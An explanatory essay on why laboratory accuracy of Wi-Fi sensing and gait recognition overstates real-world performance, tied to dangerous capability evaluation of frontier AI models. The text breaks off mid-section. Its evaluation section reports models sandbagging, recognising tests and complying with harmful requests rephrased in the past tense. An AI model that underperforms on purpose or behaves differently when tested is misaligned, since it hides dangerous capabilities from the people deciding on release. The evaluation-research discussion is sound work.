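# Why laboratory accuracy overstates what sensing models can do in use, and what this means for dangerous capability evaluation

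## What a test score claims about a sensing system or a frontier model

Wi-Fi sensing uses ordinary wireless traffic to work out whether anyone is in a space, what they are doing and sometimes who they are. These systems often score above 95% in the laboratory, as do systems that recognise people on video by their walk. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) measured 99.5% accuracy for a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which New Atlas described in 2026 in *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*. In *Same Signal, Different Story*, Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise activities from one Wi-Fi receiver's data, and its accuracy fell to as little as 20% on another receiver fed by the same antenna.

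Each figure correctly describes how a system performed on a particular set of recordings. Problems arise when someone assumes the result also applies to other buildings, people or equipment.

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) face a version of this difficulty with more at stake. Before release, they test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and they use the result to help decide whether to release it and with what protections. A score that is too low may be a worse error here than one that is too high.

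### From a radio wave to a label

A Wi-Fi transmitter begins each packet with symbols that the receiver already knows. On the way the wave bounces off walls, furniture and bodies, and it arrives by several paths at once. The receiver compares what arrived with what it expected and corrects the rest of the packet accordingly. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and on subcarrier $k$ the relation is simply

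$$R_k = H_k S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the symbol sent, $R_k$ the symbol received and $H_k$ the effect of the journey. $H_k$ is a complex number: its size gives the weakening, and its angle the shift in phase that comes from delay. Channel state information (CSI) is the receiver's estimate of $H_k$ on each frequency. Portner and colleagues write out what goes into it:

$$H_k = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \alpha_{p,k}\, e^{-j2\pi f_k \tau_p}$$

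At frequency $f_k$, each of the $P$ paths adds a term to the sum with its own attenuation $\alpha_{p,k}$ and delay $\tau_p$. A person walking through the room changes the sum by changing some of these terms. The same sum also includes reflections from the wall behind the person and from the filing cabinet.

Reading CSI from a network card requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few models. Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is easier to get. Since Wi-Fi 5, access points have been able to steer their transmissions towards a device, using a compressed report on the channel that the device sends back. Todt and colleagues point out that this report is unencrypted, so anyone within range can record it with an ordinary card.

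The last stage is a classifier, usually a neural network. Researchers record many sequences of CSI or BFI, label each one ("walking", "participant 12") and adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then scores each new sequence against every label on its list, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Training reinforces any pattern that separates the labels, whether it comes from a person's stride or from a chair that someone moved between sessions.

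New Atlas uses "radio fingerprint" to mean the pattern a body leaves in the signal. Below, "radio fingerprinting" has the narrower engineering meaning of identifying a transmitting device from small hardware flaws visible in its signal.

### From a video to a name

Gait recognition means identifying a person from the way they walk, usually on video. *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method as having two steps. Software first cuts the walker out of each frame, leaving a black-and-white silhouette. A network then turns the sequence of silhouettes into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for two walks by the same person. Silhouettes remain the dominant input, according to *MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because they suppress background and surface appearance while keeping body shape and motion. However, a poor silhouette degrades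 every later step.

To identify a person by their walk, the system compares the embedding of the new walk (the probe) with stored embeddings of known people (the gallery) and ranks the gallery by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top match is the right person.

*Gait Recognition with Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes the standard test on CASIA-B, an indoor dataset of 124 people. Researchers train a model on subjects 1 to 74 and test it on subjects 75 to 124. After training, they discard the final layer, which can only name the 74 training subjects, and keep the embedding. Four normal walks by each test subject form the gallery, and the probes are two more normal walks, two with a bag and two after a change of clothing. Guessing at random among 50 people would be right 2% of the time, so a rank-1 score of 90% is a real achievement. But that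 score is against only 50 candidates, and a gallery of 50,000 would contain far more people who walk alike.

### What the test data share with the training data

Training data are the recordings from which a model learns, and test data are the recordings on which researchers score it. What researchers can conclude from the score depends on how they separate the two.

Suppose twenty volunteers each walk through a room ten times in one afternoon. In a random split, the researchers pool the 200 recordings and draw, say, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The test recordings then have the same people, shoes, room and receiver as the training recordings. The score measures only how often the model would name the right volunteer given another walk from that afternoon. In a held-out split, the researchers instead keep back a whole person, room, device or day and test only on that.

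Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model in training and inflates the score. A recording that appears in both the training and test sets is a clear case. Sessions shared between the two sets are harder to judge, because whether they count as leakage depends on the intended use. A system that will only run in the room where it was trained can legitimately learn that room. If the system will be sold for use in other rooms, the score is inflated, because the model can rely on familiar furniture that won't be in customers' rooms.

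Recording conditions (room, people, device, day) make up a domain, and a domain shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* (2026) lists environments, devices and wireless settings as sources of shift, and adds that the settings can change over time on a single device. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test's own conditions, and it is hard to judge from a "held-out" score without knowing what the researchers held out. The CASIA-B test, for example, uses new people but the same indoor set-up.

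The test also leaves out strangers. In closed-set identification, the system chooses from a fixed list of known people, called the gallery, that always includes the right answer. An open-set system must also be able to answer "none of these". Most academic work on identification is closed-set, while deployed systems encounter people who are not in the gallery, as *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a paper on face recognition, observes. The CASIA-B test is closed-set even though its subjects are new to the network, because every probe has a match in the gallery.

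A door camera with 100 employees in its gallery might have a rank-1 accuracy of 99%. If one in five passers-by is a visitor, then 800 of every 1,000 people are employees, and the camera identifies 792 of them correctly. It also gives each of the 200 visitors an employee's name, so only 79% of its answers are correct, even though the model, the light and the way people walk have not changed.

The usual remedy is to set a threshold and have the system report a stranger when even the best match falls below it. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls this approach brittle, because the ideal threshold varies with the matching software, the operating conditions and the population, and operators have to reset it for each deployment.

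### Testing a frontier model for danger

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers start with a harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon or a criminal breaking into a company's network. They cannot stage the harm itself, so they choose a task to stand in for it, such as answering questions about laboratory technique or breaking into a simulated network. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

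The testers then have to get the best performance they can from the model. This effort is called elicitation, and it involves prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and computing budget. It also includes work on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. A weak harness can make a strong model look incapable, just as a bad silhouette can make a good gait matcher fail.

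Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold and acts on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers have made if-then commitments, which require stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on capability evaluations. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

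### Two inferences from one number

People draw two different conclusions from a test score. A buyer of a sensing system makes the transfer inference, that the system will work as well elsewhere as it did in the test. A developer who releases a model because it failed a weapons test makes the ceiling inference, that the model cannot do more than it did in the test.

A test score can be higher than a model's performance in use. In *From User Recognition to Activity Counting*, Bayik, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify what each known person was doing from Wi-Fi recordings of six volunteers in three rooms, with up to five active at once. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed detections against false ones and gives every category equal weight. The model scored 80.0% when the training and test data came from the same people and rooms, 33.9% when it was trained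 on three of the volunteers and tested on the other three, and 38.6% when it was tested in a room absent from training.

Some of the loss in accuracy on new people comes from how the researchers posed the task, since each of the model's outputs is tied to a particular person. When Bayik and colleagues had the same kind of network count only how many people were doing each activity, its error rose less on unseen people. That error was 0.29 times that of a program that always answers zero on the standard split, and 0.51 times on unseen people. For counts derived from the person-by-person model, the ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.96, which is hardly better than always answering zero.

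The ceiling inference can fail downwards, with the score lower than what the system can do. Imagine that a model succeeds at a simulated break-in once in ten attempts. A tester who allows a single attempt per task reports 10%. An attacker who can try twenty times, and can see when an attempt has worked, succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

provided that the attempts are independent and that no defender reacts to the failures. Nobody has improved the model. The attacker has only spent more on it.

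One genuine success shows that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and budget that was tested. Someone else may use a better combination. Even a success does not show that the model can cause the harm, because the task is only a stand-in for it.

One evaluation can therefore both overstate and understate what a model can do. A high score on a multiple-choice biology exam may overstate how much a model would help a novice at a laboratory bench, but because the model takes the exam without tools, the score understates what an expert could get from it. In sensing research, Todt and colleagues treat their accuracy as a lower bound on the privacy threat because they deliberately used a simple model, but they also say their controls on clothing may have inflated that accuracy.

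### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They give three reasons for it.

Many tests do not measure the capability their makers say they measure. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Models can also lower their scores by underperforming on purpose, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging.

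Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions.

No test before release can anticipate every way a system can fail. Models trained to refuse harmful requests have complied when the user merely rephrased the request in the past tense. A tester who tried only the original wording would have learned only how the models respond to that wording.

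Bengio and colleagues think test scores mostly overstate how useful models are. Benchmark questions may have appeared in the models' training data, a form of leakage usually called contamination, and tidy automated tests omit much of what real work requires. In one study they describe, an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so such examples are a poor measure of what current models can do, but the reasoning about tests does not depend on them.

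Bengio and colleagues are much less willing to treat a low score as reassuring when a test measures a dangerous capability. Results depend so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a model cannot do something. A model can also perform better after training ends if it is given more computing power when it is used. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, which could leave a dangerous capability undetected. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and the developers released the models with additional safeguards.

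## The view that lab accuracy is inflated by how the data are split

On one view, much of the gap between accuracy in the laboratory and in use arises because developers test sensing systems on data too similar to the training data. This inflates the laboratory scores, so the systems' performance declines less in use than the scores imply. The case rests on a mechanism that simple arithmetic can demonstrate, and on re-analyses in which published scores of 87% or more fell to between 15% and 66% when the models were tested on people who were not in the training data.

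### How a random split gives the answer away

A receiver produces one long stream of CSI while a volunteer walks, sits or waves. Most classifiers need short inputs of a fixed length, so researchers cut the stream into windows. Each window holds $L$ consecutive samples and starts $s$ samples after the one before. If $s$ is smaller than $L$, neighbouring windows overlap, and the share of samples they have in common is

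$$\frac{L-s}{L}$$

Overlapping windows turn a short recording into many training examples, and the overlap can be nearly total. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) locate a phone in a mine from small distortions in the earth's magnetic field. A window of 700 samples covers 14 seconds of their recordings. If each window starts one sample after the last, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 samples.

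Now suppose the researchers shuffle the windows and put 80% into the training set and 20% into the test set. With 50% overlap, each window shares half its samples with the window before it and the other half with the window after. The chance that both neighbours also land in the test set is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so for 96% of test windows, the model has trained on a window that contains half of the same measurements. With 90% overlap, 18 other windows overlap each test window, so nearly every test window shares measurements with at least one training window.

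A recording usually contains one activity, so all its windows carry the same label. Suppose recording 37 is labelled "sitting down" and has windows in both the training and test sets. The test windows resemble the training windows, so the classifier can label them correctly by recognising the recording, without learning anything about movement.

Researchers can easily remove the overlap. *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (2026), a Wi-Fi sensing paper, describes splitting each recording into four consecutive blocks. The first 70% of each block is used for training, the next 10% for validation (checking progress during development) and the last 20% for testing. A single cut near the end of the recording would leave only its late stages for testing, when the volunteer may have drifted or changed posture.

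This removes the copies, but each test window still comes from a recording the model trained on, seconds away from training data with the same label. In research that uses brain signals to identify which speaker a listener is attending to, *CoupleFlow* (2026) found that testing on windows from trials already used in training inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points.

Even if the researchers hold out whole recordings for testing, the same volunteer may appear in both the training and test sets. This makes the task easier, although recognising the volunteer does not by itself reveal the activity if everyone performed every activity equally often. The classifier only has to learn how Anna and Ben each sit down, rather than what is common to the ways people sit down.

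A model that identifies people has to be trained and tested on the same people, so the problem arises when the training and test data come from the same visit. When each person comes to the laboratory only once, their shoes, their trousers and the phone in their pocket identify them as well as their walk does.

### Scores on people the model has never met

Domonkos Varga, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs in Budapest, has re-run several published Wi-Fi activity recognisers under both kinds of split. Varga generally rebuilds the published model, trains it on a random split to see whether the score comes close to the published one, and then trains it again with all the data from some people held back for testing.

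Varga (2024), in *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, first tested ImgFi, a 2023 method that turns CSI into images and classifies them with a small image-recognition network. ImgFi's developers had reported 99.9% precision (the share of a model's answers that are correct, averaged over the activities) on WiAR, a dataset of 16 activities by 10 volunteers. Varga got 99.0% with a random split and 23.4% when testing on people absent from the training data.

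Varga's *Exposing Data Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (2024) examined three more methods. Varga's later *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (2024) traced the fault to a benchmark, CSI-HAR, which contains seven activities performed by three volunteers. Its makers had published baseline scores from a 75:25 split that ignored which volunteer each sample came from. *Why Partitioning Matters* (Varga and Cao, 2025) then re-tested another method on the same dataset.

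| Re-analysis | Dataset | Published | Random split, re-run | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage* | WiAR, 16 activities | 99.9% | 99.0% | 23.4% | 6.3% |
| *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage* | Widar3.0, 6 gestures | 99.8% | 99.5% | 47.4% | 16.7% |
| *Exposing Data Leakage* | WiAR, 16 activities | 99.4% | 95.5% | 23.1% | 6.3% |
| *Exposing Data Leakage* | Widar3.0, 6 gestures | 99.3% | 99.2% | 45.6% | 16.7% |
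| *Exposing Data Leakage* | CSI-HAR, 7 activities | 97.9% | 97.0% | 61.4% | 14.3% |
| *Mitigating Data Leakage* (best of four models) | CSI-HAR, 7 activities | 95.5% | 92.2% | 66.4% | 14.3% |
| *Why Partitioning Matters* | CSI-HAR, 7 activities | 92% | 92.9% | 60.7% | 14.3% |

The first two rows give precision and the others accuracy.

The re-run column matters because papers often leave out how they split their data. The ImgFi paper does not describe its split, so Varga had to infer it from the result. If a copy of the model reaches 99% with one split and 23% with the other, that is good evidence that the developers used the first. The re-run results do not always match the published ones so closely. One standard network in the second re-analysis reached only 80.1% on a random split, against a published 99.4%, and Varga suspects that the original developers added altered copies of their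 training data without mentioning it.

A random split also hides the usual sign of memorisation. When a model memorises its training data, its accuracy on those data keeps rising while its accuracy on other data levels off. Varga saw this pattern when the model was tested on people who were not in the training data. With the random split, both accuracies rose together, which a developer would normally take as a sign that the model was learning something general.

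Developers who rely on the leaky score can also make poor design choices. One of the re-tested methods sharpens the edges in its CSI images before classifying them. The best filter raised accuracy from 90.1% to 97.0% on a random split, but only from 58.6% to 61.4% on a new person. Varga and Cao studied compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a small device. On the random split, accuracy held at about 92.9% down to five bits, so compression that far seemed harmless. On the new person, accuracy declined gradually from 60.7% to 52.9% at three bits.

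These re-analyses establish the fall in scores more firmly than its cause. WiAR supplied 62,415 images, or about 390 for each volunteer and activity, so many images probably come from the same performance. Testing on new people therefore removes both near-copies of training images and familiar people from the test set, and Varga did not run an intermediate split to separate the two effects. The cause is clearer for CSI-HAR, where each of the 420 samples is one whole performance (three volunteers, seven activities, twenty repetitions). The samples do not overlap, so the drop of about 32 points in the last row comes from the change of person.

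However, the CSI-HAR models were trained on the first two volunteers and tested only on the third, so 60.7% means 85 correct answers out of 140 for one person. Testing on a different volunteer might have given a very different result, and training on two people gives a model little chance to learn how people vary. The Widar3.0 results also rest on one test person, and the WiAR results on two. Even the pattern of errors is unstable, which matters to anyone choosing a fall detector. With the same volunteer kept back, *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* reports that falls remained easy to recognise, while *Why Partitioning Matters* lists them among the activities that suffered most.

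Larger experiments with another sensor also support this view. Across thousands of training runs in two mines, Platte and colleagues compared random splits with stricter ones on matched configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with testing on a new device, and by 0.41 compared with testing on a new person. They still report the random-split score but label it an upper bound.

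The share of Wi-Fi studies with this problem is unknown. Varga and Cao think that the vast majority of activity-recognition studies put data from the same people in both sets, but they give no count. They also suspected the method they re-tested because its score looked implausibly high, so the cases in the table are not a random sample of the field.

### The Karlsruhe identification study

The Karlsruhe result of Todt and colleagues is harder to challenge on the grounds of how the data were split. They recruited 197 people, with an average age of 23, from a student panel in November 2024 and recorded them walking through one fixed layout. Technical faults left usable BFI for 161 people and usable CSI for 170. Each person walked there and back 20 times at a normal pace, giving about 40 walks, and then 10 times in each of four other styles.

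Each sample in this study is a whole walk, about 40 channel reports long on average, so overlapping windows are not an issue. Todt and colleagues put 80% of the normal walks into the training set and 20% into the test set, roughly 32 and 8 per person, and repeated this five times with fresh splits. Accuracy was 99.5%, plus or minus 0.38, compared with 0.6% for guessing. With only 20% of the walks for training, accuracy on BFI still exceeded 90%.

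The weak point is that each person's training and test walks come from the same visit. Participation took up to an hour, and the paper doesn't mention anyone returning on a second day. Each test walk therefore took place within about an hour of the training walks, presumably in the same shoes and clothes. The margin of 0.38 doesn't account for differences between days, because the five repeats only reshuffle walks from the same visits. But the threat that Todt and colleagues describe involves recognizing people on a different day. In their example, a state uses a coffee shop's Wi-Fi to record people on their way to a protest, and later waits for them to pass the same shop on an ordinary walk. They list long-term robustness as an open question.

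They did anticipate part of the objection. They recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant entered. If the model had learned to recognise sessions, it should have matched each empty-room recording with the person who came just before or just after. With two guesses, it succeeded 2.34% of the time. Random guessing would score about 2.5% if either neighbour counts as a match.

That is good evidence against a signature in the room itself, such as a moved chair or a drifting receiver. It doesn't rule out a cue that arrives and leaves with the participant, such as their shoes, because that cue is absent from an empty room. The network had also never trained on a recording without a walker, so its behaviour on one is an imperfect guide to which cues it uses when someone is walking.

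The tests across walking styles have the same limitation, but they still show that a change in how people walk can reduce accuracy. Todt and colleagues took the models trained on normal walking and, without retraining, tested them on people carrying a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, walking fast or passing through a turnstile. With BFI, identification remained reliable in every style, though it was somewhat weaker for fast walking and the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy was between 50% and 60% for the backpack and the crate. The CSI model lost most of its accuracy when the same people walked faster during the same visit, scoring around 10%, and its accuracy was similar for the turnstile.

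Viewpoint made a much larger difference. Four pairs of antennas recorded every walk at once, one pair from a neighbouring room. A model trained and tested on the same viewpoint did well at all four. When Todt and colleagues trained on one viewpoint and tested on another, accuracy was mostly below 5%. The best result, just over 25%, came from two antenna positions in the same spot at different heights. The researchers had predicted this failure because a body disturbs each radio path differently, so a pattern learned on one path may not appear on another.

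The paper's claim that identification works "from multiple different perspectives" is therefore true only if the attacker trains a model for each perspective. New Atlas's "nearly 100%" headline fits the first experiment but not the last.

### What the lower bound covers

Todt and colleagues claim their result is a lower bound because their attack required so little. They used a standard recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step), did no preprocessing beyond putting the measurements on a common scale, and assumed an attacker with no expertise in radio. A more capable attacker should do at least as well. Their own comparison supports this. On CSI, their network identified 82.4% of normal walks, and LW-WiID, a published method designed for CSI, did better on the full dataset.

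Write $A(m, c)$ for the accuracy of method $m$ under conditions $c$. The study then shows that

$$\max_m A(m, \text{lab}) \;\ge\; A(\text{simple}, \text{lab}) \approx 99.5\%$$

This is a lower bound on what the best method can achieve under the conditions tested. It puts no lower bound on $A(m, \text{street})$ for any method, because nobody measured accuracy on the street. If people are much harder to recognise on another day, even the best possible attack could score well below 99.5%.

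The clothing rules (no baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heeled shoes) may have inflated accuracy, but Todt and colleagues point out that the rules also made participants more alike and so harder to tell apart. They tuned the network traffic to produce as many channel reports as possible, and an everyday network may produce fewer. However, accuracy hardly changed when they retrained with fewer reports.

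A real attacker may also have more data than the researchers did. Todt and colleagues assume the attacker has continuous access to a device near the target network and occasionally gets labels, for instance from the address broadcast by a phone the person is carrying. Such an attacker could record people walking past the same coffee shop for weeks and would never need the model to work in another building. Testing in a single layout is reasonable for that attack. The most valuable addition to the study would then have been a second day of recordings, to show whether the model can still recognise people after the afternoon when they were first recorded.

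### Strangers and rare targets

Even with a clean split between training and test walks, the Karlsruhe test would include only people who were also in the training data, because it was closed-set. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test how the model handles anyone else.

*SoK*, a review of Wi-Fi biometric security by Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025), found that studies rely on overall accuracy and seldom report how often a system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one. An average can also hide a few users whom the system confuses far more often than the rest. The review's own experiment, which identifies people by a palm held about 5 cm above an antenna, is also closed-set.

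False acceptances matter most when the people sought are rare. Imagine a system looking for 10 targets among 10,000 passers-by. It detects 99.5% of the targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. It will find all 10 targets, or very nearly, and it will also raise about 100 false alarms among the other 9,990 people. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.995 \times 10}{0.995 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9990} \approx 0.09$$

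These numbers are hypothetical. The Karlsruhe study did not measure a false-alarm rate, so the 1% does not come from it. The rate also can't be inferred from the 0.5% of test walks that the model got wrong, because in those it mistook one person in its training data for another. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more targets.

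How bad 9% is depends on who receives the alarms. A shop that used them to turn people away would reject ten innocent customers for every target. A secret police force might accept having 110 people to follow instead of 10,000. So the base-rate argument undermines the claim of near-perfect identification, but the privacy concern remains, and false alarms make it worse for the people wrongly followed.

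### Losses that a clean split leaves in place

How researchers split their data can explain why a laboratory score didn't reveal a failure, but not why a model that recognises sitting down in two volunteers fails to recognise it in a third. That failure already existed under the random split, which hid it until Varga corrected the split.

The evidence suggests that leakage does not explain the whole gap between laboratory accuracy and accuracy in use. If it did, a correct split would give a lower score that held up elsewhere. Portner and colleagues' model failed on a new receiver even though the antenna was the same, and no way of splitting one receiver's recordings could have produced that loss. Leakage also cannot explain the Karlsruhe model's collapse between viewpoints, which happened with the same people in the same session.

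Platte and colleagues took clean testing furthest. They kept their trained models unchanged for 34 months, then returned to one of the mines with a newer phone, carried by a surveyor whose walks had not been in the training data. They trained the same configuration 299 times and judged it by the precision that 95% of the runs exceeded. For the places still accessible, this was 0.39, or 16.5 times chance, so a good deal of what the models had learned still applied.

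Some of the loss of accuracy had mundane causes. Much of the original route was closed, but the models could still predict places on it. The physical markers were also gone, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, which blurred the boundaries between neighbouring places. Platte and colleagues could bound the rest of the loss but not fully explain it. It includes real change in the magnetic signal and possibly the characteristics of the new phone's sensor.

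## The view that rooms, people and hardware change the signal itself

The accuracy losses that remain with a clean split may occur because the same activity produces a different signal when the room, the person or the equipment changes, so a classifier can't rely on the patterns it learned before. If this explains most of the gap, a model that passes a clean test on new people in one room may still fail in another.

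### How the room enters the measurement

The paths that make up the channel fall into two groups. The direct path and the reflections from walls and furniture stay fixed while a person moves, and the reflections from the person change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing*, build their analysis on this division. In simplified form, the channel on one frequency is

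$$H(t) = H_{\text{fixed}} + \sum_{m} a_m\, e^{-j2\pi d_m(t)/\lambda}$$

where $a_m$ is the strength of moving path $m$, $d_m(t)$ is its length at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The phase of each path depends on how many wavelengths fit into its length.

At 5 GHz the wavelength is $3\times10^8 / 5\times10^9 = 0.06$ metres, or 6 cm, so lengthening a path by 3 cm shifts its phase by half a cycle. Suppose the fixed part of the signal has strength 1 and the reflection from a person has strength 0.2. When the two are in step, they add up to 1.2. If the reflection's path grows by 3 cm, they partly cancel and leave 0.8, and the received power, which is the square of the strength, drops from 1.44 to 0.64. If the transmitter and receiver are side by side, the reflection travels out and back, so the person only has to lean back 1.5 cm to cause this drop.

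Now suppose someone moves a bookcase and this shifts the phase of the fixed part by half a cycle. A person standing exactly where they stood before now weakens the signal instead of strengthening it. With one moving path of strength $a$, the power is

$$|H|^2 = |H_{\text{fixed}}|^2 + a^2 + 2\,|H_{\text{fixed}}|\,a\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the fixed and moving parts. The last term multiplies the room by the person, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is often larger than $a^2$, the term that depends on the person alone. A developer therefore can't remove the room by measuring the power when it is empty and subtracting that. Subtraction would work on $H$ itself if its phase were reliable, but the transmitter and receiver run on separate clocks, which adds a random phase error to every packet. Taking the power gets rid of the error, at the price of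 mixing the room with the person.

As someone walks, the reflection moves in and out of step with the fixed part, so the signal rises and falls. The rate of these cycles is the Doppler shift, which equals the speed at which the path length changes divided by the wavelength. Moving the bookcase changes where the cycle starts but not its rate, so Doppler shift should be a more reliable basis for recognition than raw signal strength.

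However, Doppler shift depends on which way the person is walking. With the transmitter and receiver side by side, a person walking at speed $v$, at an angle $\theta$ to the line towards them, produces a shift of

$$f_D = \frac{2v\cos\theta}{\lambda}$$

Someone who walks straight towards the antennas at 1 metre per second produces a Doppler shift of about 33 Hz. Walking at the same speed produces 17 Hz at 60 degrees to that line and almost none at 90 degrees. Walking directly away produces −33 Hz, which power measurements alone can't distinguish from +33 Hz.

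Wang and colleagues resolve that ambiguity with three antennas in a row. The method fails if the transmitter is directly in front of the row, so they place it off to one side. With the transmitter directly in front, the recording lacks the information needed to resolve the ambiguity, so a better classifier would not help.

### A new receiver in the same room

To measure the effect of hardware alone, Portner and colleagues used a splitter to feed the signal from one antenna to eight receivers of six different models. One participant performed seven activities in an office, including squatting, clapping and running, 90 times each, and every receiver recorded the same performances.

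When Portner and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same receiver, accuracy was around 95% for several devices and 2 to 4 points lower for two ESP32s, which are cheap microcontroller boards. A model trained on a software radio, a laboratory instrument that does most of its signal processing in software, scored below 60% on every other device, with a low of 20% on one of the ESP32s. When they trained a model on one ESP32 and tested it on the other, accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points.

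Portner and colleagues traced most of the loss to automatic gain control, which continually adjusts a receiver's amplification so that the signal is neither too strong nor too weak to decode. These adjustments also scale the CSI that the receiver reports, so a classifier can mistake a change in gain for a change in the room. When the researchers sent a signal of smoothly varying strength down a cable, readings from the software radio, which has no gain control, followed it closely. Readings from two ASUS routers occasionally made large jumps, and those from the ESP32s looked almost random. A model trained only on the software radio's data had no examples of such distortions to learn from.

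The remedy was to divide each packet's values by their average size:

$$\hat H_k^{N} = \frac{\hat H_k}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\hat H_i|}$$

Here $\hat H_k$ is the reported CSI on subcarrier $k$, and $K$ is the number of subcarriers. The division discards the overall level of each packet and keeps the differences between frequencies. After retraining, accuracy exceeded 82% for every pair of devices and 95% for most. Portner and colleagues also tried correcting the fixed distortion that each receiver adds across its frequencies, but this brought no notable improvement. Three other network designs also lost accuracy from one receiver to another and recovered much of it with the same division.

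Because every receiver recorded the same performances, a model tested on a new device had already trained on each of those squats and claps, as recorded by another device. Unfamiliar movements therefore can't have caused the original collapse, which makes it stronger evidence that hardware matters. The corrected scores also overstate how well the model would do in a customer's home, where the movements would be new as well. With the correction, the worst pairs still lost 10 to 15 points.

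The success of such a simple correction also limits how much the physical explanation can account for, because it means the receivers changed the form of the data without destroying the information needed to recognise an activity. In a separate test, Portner and colleagues deliberately varied the channel and measured how much each device's CSI revealed about the changes. The differences between devices were fairly small, and the researchers expect them to matter mainly for tasks that need high precision, such as timing a reflection.

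### A new place

Wang and colleagues tested a change of place on Widar3.0, a dataset in which 16 people performed six gestures in five environments, facing five directions. They mainly studied the received signal strength indicator (RSSI), a single number for the total power of a packet, rounded to about 1 decibel. Unlike CSI, it is available on nearly all Wi-Fi devices. In a separate experiment, they tracked a walking person from RSSI alone with a median error of 0.78 to 0.91 metres, compared with 0.51 to 0.60 metres from CSI.

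For the gestures, the researchers trained the same type of network on several kinds of input. They first split the samples at random, using 70% for training. They then trained only on samples from one location and one receiver, and tested on all the other locations and receivers. Random guessing would score about 17%.

| Input to the network | Random split | Other locations and receivers |
|---|---|---|
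| Doppler shift and delay, from CSI | 93.9% | 76.7% |
| Doppler-based velocity profile, from several receivers' CSI | 85.0% | 42.2% |
| Doppler shift and direction, from RSSI only | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| CSI amplitude | – | 36.6% |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. The velocity profile beat RSSI by almost 10 points on the random split but did worse than RSSI in new places. A developer who relied on the laboratory result would have chosen the velocity profile.

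The drops in accuracy overstate the effect of place. The random split left about 116,000 samples for training and the stricter test left 5,224, so some of the loss must come from having less data. Comparing the methods within the last column is safer, because they all had the same small training set. The 40-point spread between them comes from how each method represents the signal. Most of it fits the physics, since raw amplitude, which depends heavily on the fixed paths, did worst, and Doppler shift combined with delay did best. The velocity profile is an exception, but it is built from several receivers' data, so training on a single receiver may have put it at a disadvantage.

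Homes are a harder test than a gesture dataset. In *Data Distribution Dynamics in Real-World WiFi-Based Patient Activity Monitoring for Home Healthcare*, Monjur, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people in eight places, mostly living rooms. Their network distinguished ten activities with 82% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same places, split 80:20, but only 42% in places absent from training. The loss was largest in a cluttered living room and smaller in a laboratory with fewer objects, as the multipath explanation predicts. In the new places, the model often labelled drinking as no activity, a serious failing if a carer wants to know whether a patient is drinking enough.

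The rooms account for only part of that 40-point difference. Five of the six living rooms had a single participant, so a new room usually meant a new person too. Test data from the same sessions as the training data may also have raised the 82% figure. Adapting the model to the new places recovered part of the loss.

### A new person

Monjur and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a new person. Of the people they had recorded in one room, they kept two in the training data and left three out. Accuracy on those three was 12 to 20% lower, a smaller loss than in most new rooms.

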